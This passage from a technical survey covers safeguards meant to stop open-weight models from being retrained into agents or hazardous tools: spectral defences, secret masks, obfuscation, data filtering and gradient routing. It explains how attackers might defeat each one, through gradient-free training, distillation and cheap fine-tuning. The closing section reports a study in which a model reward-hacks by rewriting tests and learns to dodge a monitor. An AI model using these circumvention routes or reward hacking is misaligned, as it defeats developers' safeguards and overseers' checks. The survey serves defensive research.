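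Most of the earlier defences work differently. When Rosati and colleagues inspected models protected by RMU, RepNoise, TAR and others, the singular values looked much like those of the unprotected model. They suspect that these methods make the loss surface unusually flat for harmful data, so that a normal training step achieves little. If so, an attacker would benefit from making the surface steeper, which SpecDef with a small multiplier does.

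They applied it to 20 layers of each protected model, with $\alpha$ at 10, then repeated an attack that the defences had withstood for 510 updates. The RMU model passed 60% after 23 updates and the RepNoise model after 26. TAR held up better. Its average score was 51% after 70 updates, and at least one run broke the model.

Neither result rules out defences that leave a skill out of the weights, since those don't depend on how steep or flat the surface is. Rosati and colleagues also suggest that SpecDef could stop well-meaning users from accidentally training away a model's refusals, which Hahm and colleagues found often happens during harmless agentic training. But SpecDef would do this by stopping the agentic training too.

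### Keeping part of the network secret

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* proposes a method that tries to hide from the attacker which weights were trained. Before pretraining, the developer runs 500 warm-up steps, ranks all the weights by the size of their gradients, and selects the top 70%, called the mask. Pretraining then changes only those weights, while the other 30% keep their random starting values. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps the mask secret.

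Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask changes both the trained and the untrained weights. The trained weights were fitted to the untrained ones' existing values, so changing the untrained ones breaks that fit. The paper supports this by measuring the loss as weights move in random directions. The loss stays low when only the trained weights move and rises sharply when all the weights do.

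The largest test used a model with the same design as TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning all the weights without the mask. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2 it is to decide whether a film review is positive, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question.

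| Task | Chance | Ordinary pretraining, before → after | Masked pretraining, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 33% | 36.8% → 71.2% | 32.8% → 59.5% |
| SST-2 | 50% | 50.7% → 83.1% | 50.8% → 76.0% |
| QNLI | 50% | 50.6% → 79.4% | 50.7% → 63.8% |

The mask made fine-tuning less effective, and more passes over the data or a different learning rate did not make up the difference. The gap on MNLI was smaller with LoRA, where the protected model scored 61.2% and the ordinary model 66.9%. But "non-fine-tunable" overstates the effect, because the protected model still made more than three-quarters of the ordinary model's gain on MNLI.

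A bigger problem is that the "before" scores are all close to chance. Two models that are both guessing will get similar scores, so the similarity is not good evidence for the paper's claim that masking does no harm to the released model. Pretraining was very short, at 20,000 updates of 32 texts with 256 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens. That is one token for every seven parameters. With 30% of its weights idle, the masked model may simply have learned less and so been a worse starting point for fine-tuning. But a random mask of the same size gave a model that was easier to fine-tune, which counts against this explanation and shows that the choice of weights matters as well as their number. A convincing test would need a model capable enough to be worth protecting.

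### Could an attacker work out the mask?

The paper considers an attacker who looks at the size of each weight's gradient. These sizes overlap for trained and untrained weights, so the paper concludes that nobody could reliably distinguish the two using only a few observations. This is a fairly weak attacker, who is assumed not to know what share of the weights the mask covers.

The paper's gradient plot offers a better clue. It omits near-zero gradients for clarity, and most of those belong to untrained weights. An attacker could therefore guess the mask by freezing every weight with a near-zero gradient and training the rest. The guess would contain mistakes, but a partly correct mask might recover much of the lost performance.

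Anyone with the same software and random seed could also identify the untrained weights by regenerating the initial random values and checking which weights still have them. The experiments used a fixed seed, 42, but a developer can prevent this by keeping the seed secret.

The attacker could also ignore the mask and continue pretraining all the weights on ordinary text until the idle 30% have adapted. In this experiment, pretraining used about as many tokens in total as 39 of the RL updates assumed in the cost estimate for TAR. Nobody has measured how much text this would take for a model pretrained at full scale.

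A secret mask has an advantage over SpecDef because the developer can share it with trusted users. In the tests, people who had the mask and trained only the selected weights did as well as or better than those without it. At one bit per weight, the mask for this model is a file of about 140 megabytes. If it leaked, every copy of the model would lose its protection.

### Making the backward pass expensive

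Using a model requires only a forward pass, which computes its output. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) exploit this difference in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. They replace parts of a model with deep stacks of small layers and train each stack to reproduce the part it replaces. The backward pass must keep the intermediate results of all these layers in memory, so training requires disproportionately more computing resources than use. The unfamiliar structure also makes ordinary fine-tuning harder.

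Sakamoto and colleagues accept that an attacker who can see the weights and the architecture can reverse simple structural defences. Their own defence may have the same weakness, because an attacker could try to fit an ordinary layer to the stack, just as a developer can fit the stack to an ordinary layer.

### Publishing something other than ordinary weights

Publishing only a quantized model and keeping the full-precision weights private is a weak barrier to further training. An attacker can convert the 4-bit values back into higher-precision numbers and train those, or leave the 4-bit values frozen and apply LoRA, a standard method called QLoRA. An attacker can also train the 4-bit values directly. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) uses the gradient to choose promising changes to the stored values, then keeps those that lower the loss. It reports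 consistent gains on reasoning and instruction-following tasks.

Obfuscation goes further and replaces the weights with something else that gives the same answers. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, publish the parameters of a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point $x_0$ from its derivatives there:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{m=0}^{N} \frac{f^{(m)}(x_0)}{m!}(x - x_0)^m.$$

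Users can run the model but do not receive the original weights. In the developers' tests, attempts to reconstruct those weights by training on data failed. The method also lets the developer slow the model down to discourage large-scale misuse.

Slow inference hinders an agent more than a chatbot. If the model takes ten times as long, a five-second answer takes fifty seconds, but a day of RL rollouts takes ten days. However, *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) argues that schemes like this one have no formal security foundation, and proposes precise definitions of what an attacker must be unable to do. Hiding the original weights also doesn't necessarily prevent training, because an attacker might be able to train the published parameters without recovering the originals.

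Rosati and colleagues suggest compilation, encryption and secure hardware as future work because none of them relies on slowing training down. A compiled release would be a program with the weights built in, but on an ordinary computer it must still load those weights into memory, where a skilled owner can read them. Secure hardware could prevent that, but users could then no longer inspect or change the model, so it would hardly count as open-weight.

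### Training without gradients

Several of these barriers assume that an attacker needs the backward pass. Gradient-free methods do without it. One of them, MeZO, appeared in 2023. It picks a random direction $\mathbf{z}$ in the space of all the weights, measures the loss a small distance $\epsilon$ to either side, and estimates the gradient as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon\mathbf{z}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon\mathbf{z})}{2\epsilon}\,\mathbf{z}.$$

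*TerMeZO* (2026) reports that this takes no more memory than running the model, and that later work has extended the approach to quantized models and RL. *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost* (2025) describes a version that keeps the weights as true low-bit numbers during training.

Evolution strategies use many random directions at once. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to apply them to all the weights of models with billions of parameters. In each round, they make 30 copies of the model, add different random noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i$ to each and score the copies on a task. They then move the original towards the noise that helped:

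$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $Z_i$ is the score of copy $i$, rescaled so that the scores average zero.

They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. Evolution strategies raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best RL run. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, started at 0.1%. RL raised its score to at most 0.5%, but evolution strategies raised it to 14.4%.

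This is a problem for defences like TokenBuncher, which lower a model's entropy so that its answers are nearly identical and RL has nothing to compare. In Qiu and colleagues' method, each copy of the model gives its single most likely answer, so all the variety comes from the noise in the weights. Low entropy would not stop such an attack unless every copy also earned the same score. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on TokenBuncher.

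Evolution strategies can also train agents. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them in *Agentic ESOpt* to train Qwen3.5-4B to solve Sudoku puzzles over many turns, rewarding it only for a complete solution. Training took 8.41 gigabytes of memory, the same as running the model, while GRPO took 58.88. The table shows how often each model solved the puzzle.

| Cells to fill | Untrained | Best GRPO run | Evolution strategies |
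|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

Zheng and colleagues expected evolution strategies to have the advantage on the longest puzzles. GRPO adds up a term for every action, so its gradient estimate gets noisier as attempts get longer. Evolution strategies try one change to the weights for a whole attempt, however long. The evidence is thin because each row covers only 32 test puzzles, so the 12.5-point lead in the last row amounts to four puzzles. The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model to use websites, raising its success rate from 29.5% to 36.2%. They did this on four processors that could not have held a full RL run.

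Gradient-free training gets around the Apple team's lock, which makes only the backward pass computationally intensive, but it doesn't automatically get around SpecDef. In the two-parameter example, random noise of 0.001 in $u$ adds 0.5 to the loss, while the same noise in $v$ adds half a millionth. The scores would then reflect almost only the damage from $u$. An attacker would have to leave the steep layers unchanged, but might lose little of the improvement from training by doing so. In *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026), evolution strategies raised Qwen3-8B's score on Countdown from 29.2% to 58.7% when they changed the whole model, and to 52.4% when they changed one well-chosen layer.

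These methods seem better suited to adapting an existing model than to pretraining one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining this way needs very large numbers of noisy copies of the model, and that methods that use a single direction per update, like MeZO, are unsuitable. An attacker who has to teach a model a skill from scratch may therefore still want gradients.

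### Copying the model into another one

Distillation avoids the protected weights altogether. The attacker runs the protected model on a large set of prompts, records its outputs, and trains an unprotected model (the student) to reproduce them. With the weights on their own machine, attackers can record the probability of every possible next token as well as the text, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{protected}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

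where $x$ is a piece of text and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the protected model's. No company can limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones. SpecDef and private masks offer no resistance, because both are designed to leave the outputs intact. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford distillation from their analysis.

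Building an agent this way would require few new techniques, since Song and colleagues already trained a software agent on other models' trajectories. An attacker could put the protected model into a scaffold, let it try each task several times, keep the successful attempts and train the student on them. Even a chatbot can supply usable examples, as Golubev and colleagues' model did before they converted it into an agent. The student has no safeguard, so the attacker could then train it further with RL.

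The student will usually end up somewhat weaker than the model it copies, and a barrier to training can still protect that difference if the protected model is far ahead of every unprotected one.

Distillation can copy only what the protected model does. If the model never recovers from its own mistakes, its trajectories contain no examples of recovery for a student model to learn from.

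## Leaving the data out of pretraining: Deep Ignorance and agent trajectories

Most of the safeguards described so far try to suppress a finished model's abilities or make it hard to train further. A developer can also leave the relevant text out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of tokens. An attacker then has no suppressed ability to recover and must teach the model the missing material.

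O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on hazardous biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

### How the filter works

The full filter has two stages. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The first stage passes any training document with fewer than two of those terms, which clears more than 90% of the data with little computation. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents identifies which of the remaining documents to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

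Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructive material. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A milder version used the classifier in the second phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

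The usual WMDP biology questions are too easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on both tests, but about as well on general ones.

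### What the attack cost

The attack fine-tuned each model on the documents that had supplied the word list, in two passes totalling about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood it, while earlier defences typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

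Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it costs very little. At six operations per parameter per token, 300 million tokens take

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. One H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in roughly nine hours, for about $17 at $2 per processor-hour. The real runs took 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $70 at the same rate. Pretraining used some 1,800 times as many tokens, or about $32,000 worth of computation by the same arithmetic. The experiment therefore leaves almost the whole range between a cheap attack and training from scratch unexplored.

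O'Brien and colleagues accept that anybody who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands more, but they expect data to be the bottleneck. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. An attacker doesn't need the tests, but even a tenth of the $200,000 is far more than the computation costs, so the protection depends mainly on how scarce the data are.

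The filter also offers no protection when the facts are in the model's context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Models that have undergone unlearning likewise recover facts through search tools. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering from the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

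### Filtering single tokens

A document about farming may contain two sentences on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, and used the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank placeholder. For the same drop in medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's ability in neighbouring areas of biology than filtering whole documents.

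After token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios measure how weak the model is at this task on release, not how much effort an attacker would need to teach it.

For that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared each with a model treated with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed this many times more tokens than against RMU:

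| Safeguard | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their pretraining compute. This held for every safeguard, but RMU weakened fastest as models grew. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore grows with model size, even though the protection it gives shrinks relative to pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford also warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

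Document filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it beat other safeguards by more than a factor of ten. It looked weaker still in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with DETER, where a model pretrained without medical documents caught up after only 100,000 tokens. The choice of test probably explains much of the gap. *Deep Ignorance* tested for particular facts, which a model can't state if they were never in its training data. The other two studies measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and a model can learn a field's vocabulary and conventions from a small sample.

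Agentic skill seems closer to the second case, as Chung and colleagues' theorem prover suggests by how quickly it recovered the ability to call tools. The comparison is imperfect because that model had the ability before, but a developer shouldn't assume that filtering out agentic data would withstand 300 million tokens of fine-tuning because filtering out biology data did.

### Half the biology data

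OpenAI tried a milder form of data filtering on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused its filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that scored about the same on general tests and was trained on those datasets in full. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did not fall behind on biology, so the cut appears not to have worked.

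This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is a much weaker step than removing a subject. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that a small rise in the error rate made a good filter much less effective, so a filter that leaves half the material in place should achieve very little. Wallace and colleagues also draw a more hopeful conclusion, that an attacker may not gain much by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology. If leaving out half the data made no difference, adding it back may not help the attacker.

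To make a model resist being trained into an agent, a developer would have to remove nearly all agent trajectories from the pretraining data. Removing half of them would probably accomplish nothing.

### How much agent data a model sees

The obvious data to leave out is agent trajectories, records of tool calls, and traces of what a program does as it runs. Developers now add large amounts of this data on purpose, usually in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning.

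Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, is a well-documented example. According to *CWM* (2025), the team trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more in mid-training. Data made specially for the model formed 30% of that second stage, or about 1.5 trillion tokens, which is 12% of the total. This data included 3 million agent trajectories from 3,150 code repositories, and line-by-line records of the variables in 120 million Python functions as they ran.

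Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used less in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*. They trained a Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion additional tokens of agent data and reasoning text to make AgentFounder, a web research agent. They note that the developers of GLM-4.5 also included synthetic trajectories in mid-training.

None of these totals includes what an ordinary web crawl picks up, such as terminal sessions that programmers paste into forums. But the deliberate additions are easy to leave out. The developer made or collected them and knows which files they are in, so no classifier is needed. And because mid-training comes late, a developer could publish the model as it stood before that stage and keep the more agentic version private. This would cost far less than pretraining two models. (Gradient routing tries to get both versions from one training run.)

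### What the missing data would cost an attacker

In the most relevant comparison, Su and colleagues applied the same supervised fine-tuning to the original Qwen3 base model and to a version trained on extra agent data, using three fine-tuning datasets. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that require persistent web searching, and GAIA covers a wider range of assistant tasks.

| Fine-tuning set | BrowseComp, without → with agent mid-training | GAIA, without → with |
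|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9% → 31.4% | 67.0% → 72.8% |
| B | 28.6% → 39.9% | 71.8% → 72.8% |
| C | 24.5% → 38.8% | 68.9% → 71.8% |

Mid-training improved scores every time. On BrowseComp, though, a Qwen3 chat model of the same size scored 0.5% with tools, so fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the gap in scores between the chat model and the agent. On GAIA, mid-training added 1.0 to 5.8 points to scores that were already near 70%. A developer who left out the mid-training data would make the eventual agent somewhat worse but wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

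The comparison may understate the effect of a thorough filter, since the original Qwen3 base model could have seen some agent data too. AliceAI's base model without tool-use records also scored lower after RL. But Su and colleagues got part of their gain with 50 billion tokens, a sixth of the full amount, which raised the BrowseComp score from 26.9% to 31.4% with fine-tuning set A. This suggests a filter would lose a good deal of its effect if it let some agent data through.

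Software agents show the same pattern. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned two base models on a stronger model's successful attempts at about 2,400 real programming tasks. The stronger model was Kimi-K2. Qwen2.5-72B, which Su and colleagues class as a general-purpose model, then solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5-Air, from the family with agent trajectories in its mid-training, solved 35.2%. A model can therefore reach a respectable score without belonging to a family known for such data. The result isn't evidence that agent data does harm, because the two models differ in size and design.

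### Whether ordinary text teaches the same skills

Even if a developer removes all data deliberately created to show agent behavior, the remaining corpus still contains code, manuals, bug reports and forum threads. In a typical thread, somebody describes an error, tries a suggested fix, reports what happened and tries another, which is an agent trajectory in a different format. Shell tutorials also pair commands with their output, and the history of a code repository records which changes followed each complaint.

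A filter for this material could copy the two stages of *Deep Ignorance*. A word list would flag documents containing tool-call markers, shell prompts or test logs, and a classifier would then pick out those that show someone acting, seeing a result and acting again. This filter would catch much of the data that makes a coding assistant useful. *Deep Ignorance* could remove 8% of its documents because the model's other abilities depended little on them.

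A subtler option is loss masking. The developer could let the model read whole threads and terminal sessions but train it to predict only the output and explanations, not the commands. The model might then learn what an error message means without practising what to type next. Nobody appears to have tried this. In the medical experiments, loss masking was much easier to reverse than removing the data. It would also be hard to separate explanations from commands, since "run the tests again" is both an explanation and an action.

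Execution traces raise the same difficulty. Meta's team added them to help the model understand what code does, which helps it debug programs and answer questions about them. Leaving the traces out would make the model worse at those tasks as well as at acting as an agent.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but works badly for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Filtering may therefore work badly on persistence after a mistake. The format of a tool call is precise knowledge, but persistence looks more like a tendency, since Zhu and colleagues found it spread thinly across ordinary choices.

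Adding bad examples might not help either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training filtered models on the false biology often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The risk of backfiring is greater with agents, because failed attempts are useful training data. Meta's team kept failures in its collection so that the model would learn how the computer responds, and Su and colleagues reused trajectories that earlier projects had discarded.

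### A model from 1930 learns to fix software

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model that comes close to a natural experiment. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on English text from before 1931. A "modern twin" with the same design was trained on web pages, which include some code. The old-text model knows a little about later events, such as the founding of the United Nations, so some newer documents got past the filter. But it can't have seen much about computers.

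Levine and colleagues showed models of this kind a few Python functions in the prompt and asked for new ones. The models managed only one-line programs and small edits to the examples, and did far worse than models trained on the web.

Another developer, ricdomolm, then fine-tuned the old-text model as a software agent on 100,000 trajectories of an agent repairing code, according to the model card *talkie-1930-coder*. Over five runs on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 4.48% on average, or about 20 problems. The modern twin, with the same fine-tuning, solved 5.75%, or about 26.

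Both scores are low, and the runs varied enough that the gap between them may be partly noise. Still, a model whose pretraining data ended before the first electronic computers learned from trajectories alone to fix a few bugs in real Python projects. That cutoff removed more than any filter will, and it did not keep the score at zero.

The low scores also suggest that good agents owe much of their ability to ordinary code in pretraining. *Training Data for Coding Assistants* reports that SWE-agent-LM-32B, which the SWE-bench team made from a Qwen coding model with just 5,000 trajectories, solved 40.2% of the full benchmark. The modern twin saw twenty times as many trajectories and did far worse, but it is a smaller model and its pretraining included far less code than a dedicated coding model's. Leaving ordinary code out of pretraining would therefore hold an attacker back, but it would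 also leave the developer with a tool that can't help programmers.

A poor starting score doesn't protect a model for long. Dettmers (2026), who helped develop the SERA agents, recalls taking an 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 24% on SWE-bench.

### Where an attacker gets the data

Filtering data out of pretraining protects a model only while that data is hard to find elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues kept their removed documents private, and information about genuinely dangerous biology would be harder to collect than the research papers in WMDP. Agent trajectories, however, are easy to find because companies and universities release them for free.

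Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, 2026) released 313,000 software trajectories from NVIDIA, all generated with an open-weight model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on them solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Meta's model, which is the same size, was trained on over a trillion tokens of special data and then with extensive RL. It reached 65.8%, but only when it generated several repairs for each problem and submitted the best one. Shen and colleagues' trajectories are also public.

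An attacker who wants more agent trajectories can make them. *mini-coder* generated 400,000, about 5.5 billion tokens, with an open model of 30 billion parameters. Su and colleagues turned ordinary web text into agent data by having a model write questions about it, plan an answer and choose the first tool call, without running the tool. RL needs no collected trajectories, only a program that can check the results. Together AI used 200 steps of RL to raise an agent's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%. No comparable program exists for checking biological protocols.

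That leaves the price of computation, which the table estimates for several amounts of training, using the same arithmetic as before and $2 per H100-hour. It assumes 13,750 tokens per trajectory (the *mini-coder* average) for the old-text model and 32,768 for NVIDIA's. The estimates exclude the cost of producing the data and the extra computation that long texts require.

| Training | Tokens | Parameters used per token | H100-hours | Cost |
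|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Deep Ignorance* attack | 300 million | 6.9 billion | 9 | $17 |
| One pass over the old-text model's 100,000 trajectories | 1.4 billion | 13 billion | 75 | $150 |
| One pass over NVIDIA's 313,000 trajectories | 10 billion | 32 billion | 1,400 | $2,800 |
| AgentFounder's mid-training | 300 billion | 3 billion | 3,800 | $7,600 |
| The special data in Code World Model's mid-training | 1.5 trillion | 32 billion | 200,000 | $400,000 |

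Replacing everything Meta added would cost millions for a model with hundreds of billions of active parameters. An attacker has little reason to do it, because fine-tuning on NVIDIA's trajectories costs less than a hundredth as much and gives a similar score on this benchmark. The full mid-training might matter more for longer or less familiar tasks, but nobody has compared the two approaches on those.

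Filtering would stay effective longer for work that leaves few public records and that no program can check, such as negotiating a contract over several weeks. Even there, some of the skill may carry over from tasks with plenty of data. Ludwig and colleagues trained an agent only on Python, and it still solved 44.1% of a benchmark covering nine other languages, including Rust, Java and Go.

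## Building a skill into a removable part: gradient routing

A developer who filters agent data out of pretraining gets a model without agentic skill, and needs a second model to have that skill in-house. Gradient routing is meant to produce both models from one training run. The developer confines the skill to a known set of parameters during training, keeps the full model private, and deletes those parameters before publishing the rest. The separation has to be built in from the start because, as Rathi and Radford note, ordinary models aren't organised so that a single skill can be cut out afterwards.

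### How routing works

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer decide which examples change which parameters:

1. Add a block of extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Label the training examples that show the unwanted skill.
3. Let the whole model make its predictions as usual, but allow labelled examples to update only the extra block.
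4. After training, delete the block and repair any damage with a little ordinary training.

In its simplest form, the update for block $k$ is

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \sum_i m_{ik}\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \mathcal{L}(x_i; \theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the mask $m_{ik}$ is 1 if example $x_i$ may update the block and 0 if it may not.

Suppose a model has a core and a removable block, which contribute amounts $a$ and $b$ to an agentic skill. The model has mastered the skill when $a + b = 1$, and its loss on an agent trajectory is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)^2$. Both amounts start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. The model trains on three documents, one of which is mislabelled.

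| Document | Label | May update | $a$ (core) | $b$ (block) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conversation | Ordinary | Both | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Trajectory | Agentic | Block only | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3. Trajectory | Ordinary (wrong) | Both | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The loss on trajectories is now zero, so repeating the documents changes nothing. Deleting the block leaves the core with a quarter of the skill, but the core would have kept half if document 3 had come first. A data filter using the same labels would drop document 2 and train the core on document 3, raising $a$ to 0.5 after one pass, 0.75 after two and nearly 1 with further passes.

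Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples builds useful features in the block, and those features also help the model predict similar unlabelled examples. The model then makes smaller errors on those examples, so the core has less to learn from them. In one demonstration, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations, but "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

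### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

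They then routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that part at first raised the loss slightly more on general web text than on biology papers. After 32 steps of repair and a short attack that retrained the model on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.032 on web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the biology figure, so the deletion had removed more than the ability to predict those tokens. But the attack used only two papers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would resist retraining on thousands.

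In the RL experiment, a small network learned to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The trainer could only sometimes check which one it had reached. Cloud and colleagues routed the checked attempts into two modules, one for reaching the diamond and one for reaching the ghost, and then used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares open to checking, this worked about as well as other methods did with 30%. Simply penalising the network for reaching the ghost taught it to avoid the ghost when the trainer could check and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise.

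### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and measured how much of the unwanted knowledge reaches the core. In its version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), examples labelled as unwanted update only the removable part. Clearly ordinary examples train the core with the removable part switched off, so that the core learns to work alone. Uncertain examples train both parts.

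One experiment measured leakage by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, then removing the part meant to hold Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the core learned as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A data filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. However, agentic text is harder to distinguish from ordinary text than Spanish is from English.

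In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did.

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
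| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Under attack, SGTM lasted as long as the stricter filter and seven times as long as RMU. Part of this resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall, because when the model trained with the milder filter started from the same general ability, SGTM's lead over it faded late in the attack. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

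The attack used about two-thirds as much biology text as the training data contained. But the model is so small that one H100 would finish in about twelve minutes at the processor speed assumed for the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

### One model with several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each restricted subject its own module. The main model had 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be turned on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model for about the compute needed to train one.

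Removing a module worked about as well as filtering at every size. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well, though that fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of training an ordinary model needs to predict the same text equally well. When half the labels were missing, a filtered model scored 85% on the restricted subjects and GRAM scored 60%. GRAM's advantage is large, but 60% is still high. A model can learn much about predicting specialised text from general text.

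Better isolation also reduces general ability. Using children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often restricted text could update the core as well as its module. The model scored 69% on the removed subjects and 90% on ordinary ones when restricted text never updated the core, and 89% and 97% when it always did.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as early research that the company has not applied to any production model. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

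### Routing inside an agent's training

In the experiment closest to removing agentic skill, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward hacking from an agent. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes how they added two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an attempt as reward hacking, that attempt could update only the neurons due for deletion.

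In one RL experiment, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles while the monitor could recognise only one of three ways to cheat. Penalising flagged attempts taught the model to cheat in another way about 26% of the time. With gradient routing and deletion, it cheated 1.6% of the time, down from 4.7% before RL. Its success on puzzles where cheating was impossible rose from 60.2% to 79.2%.

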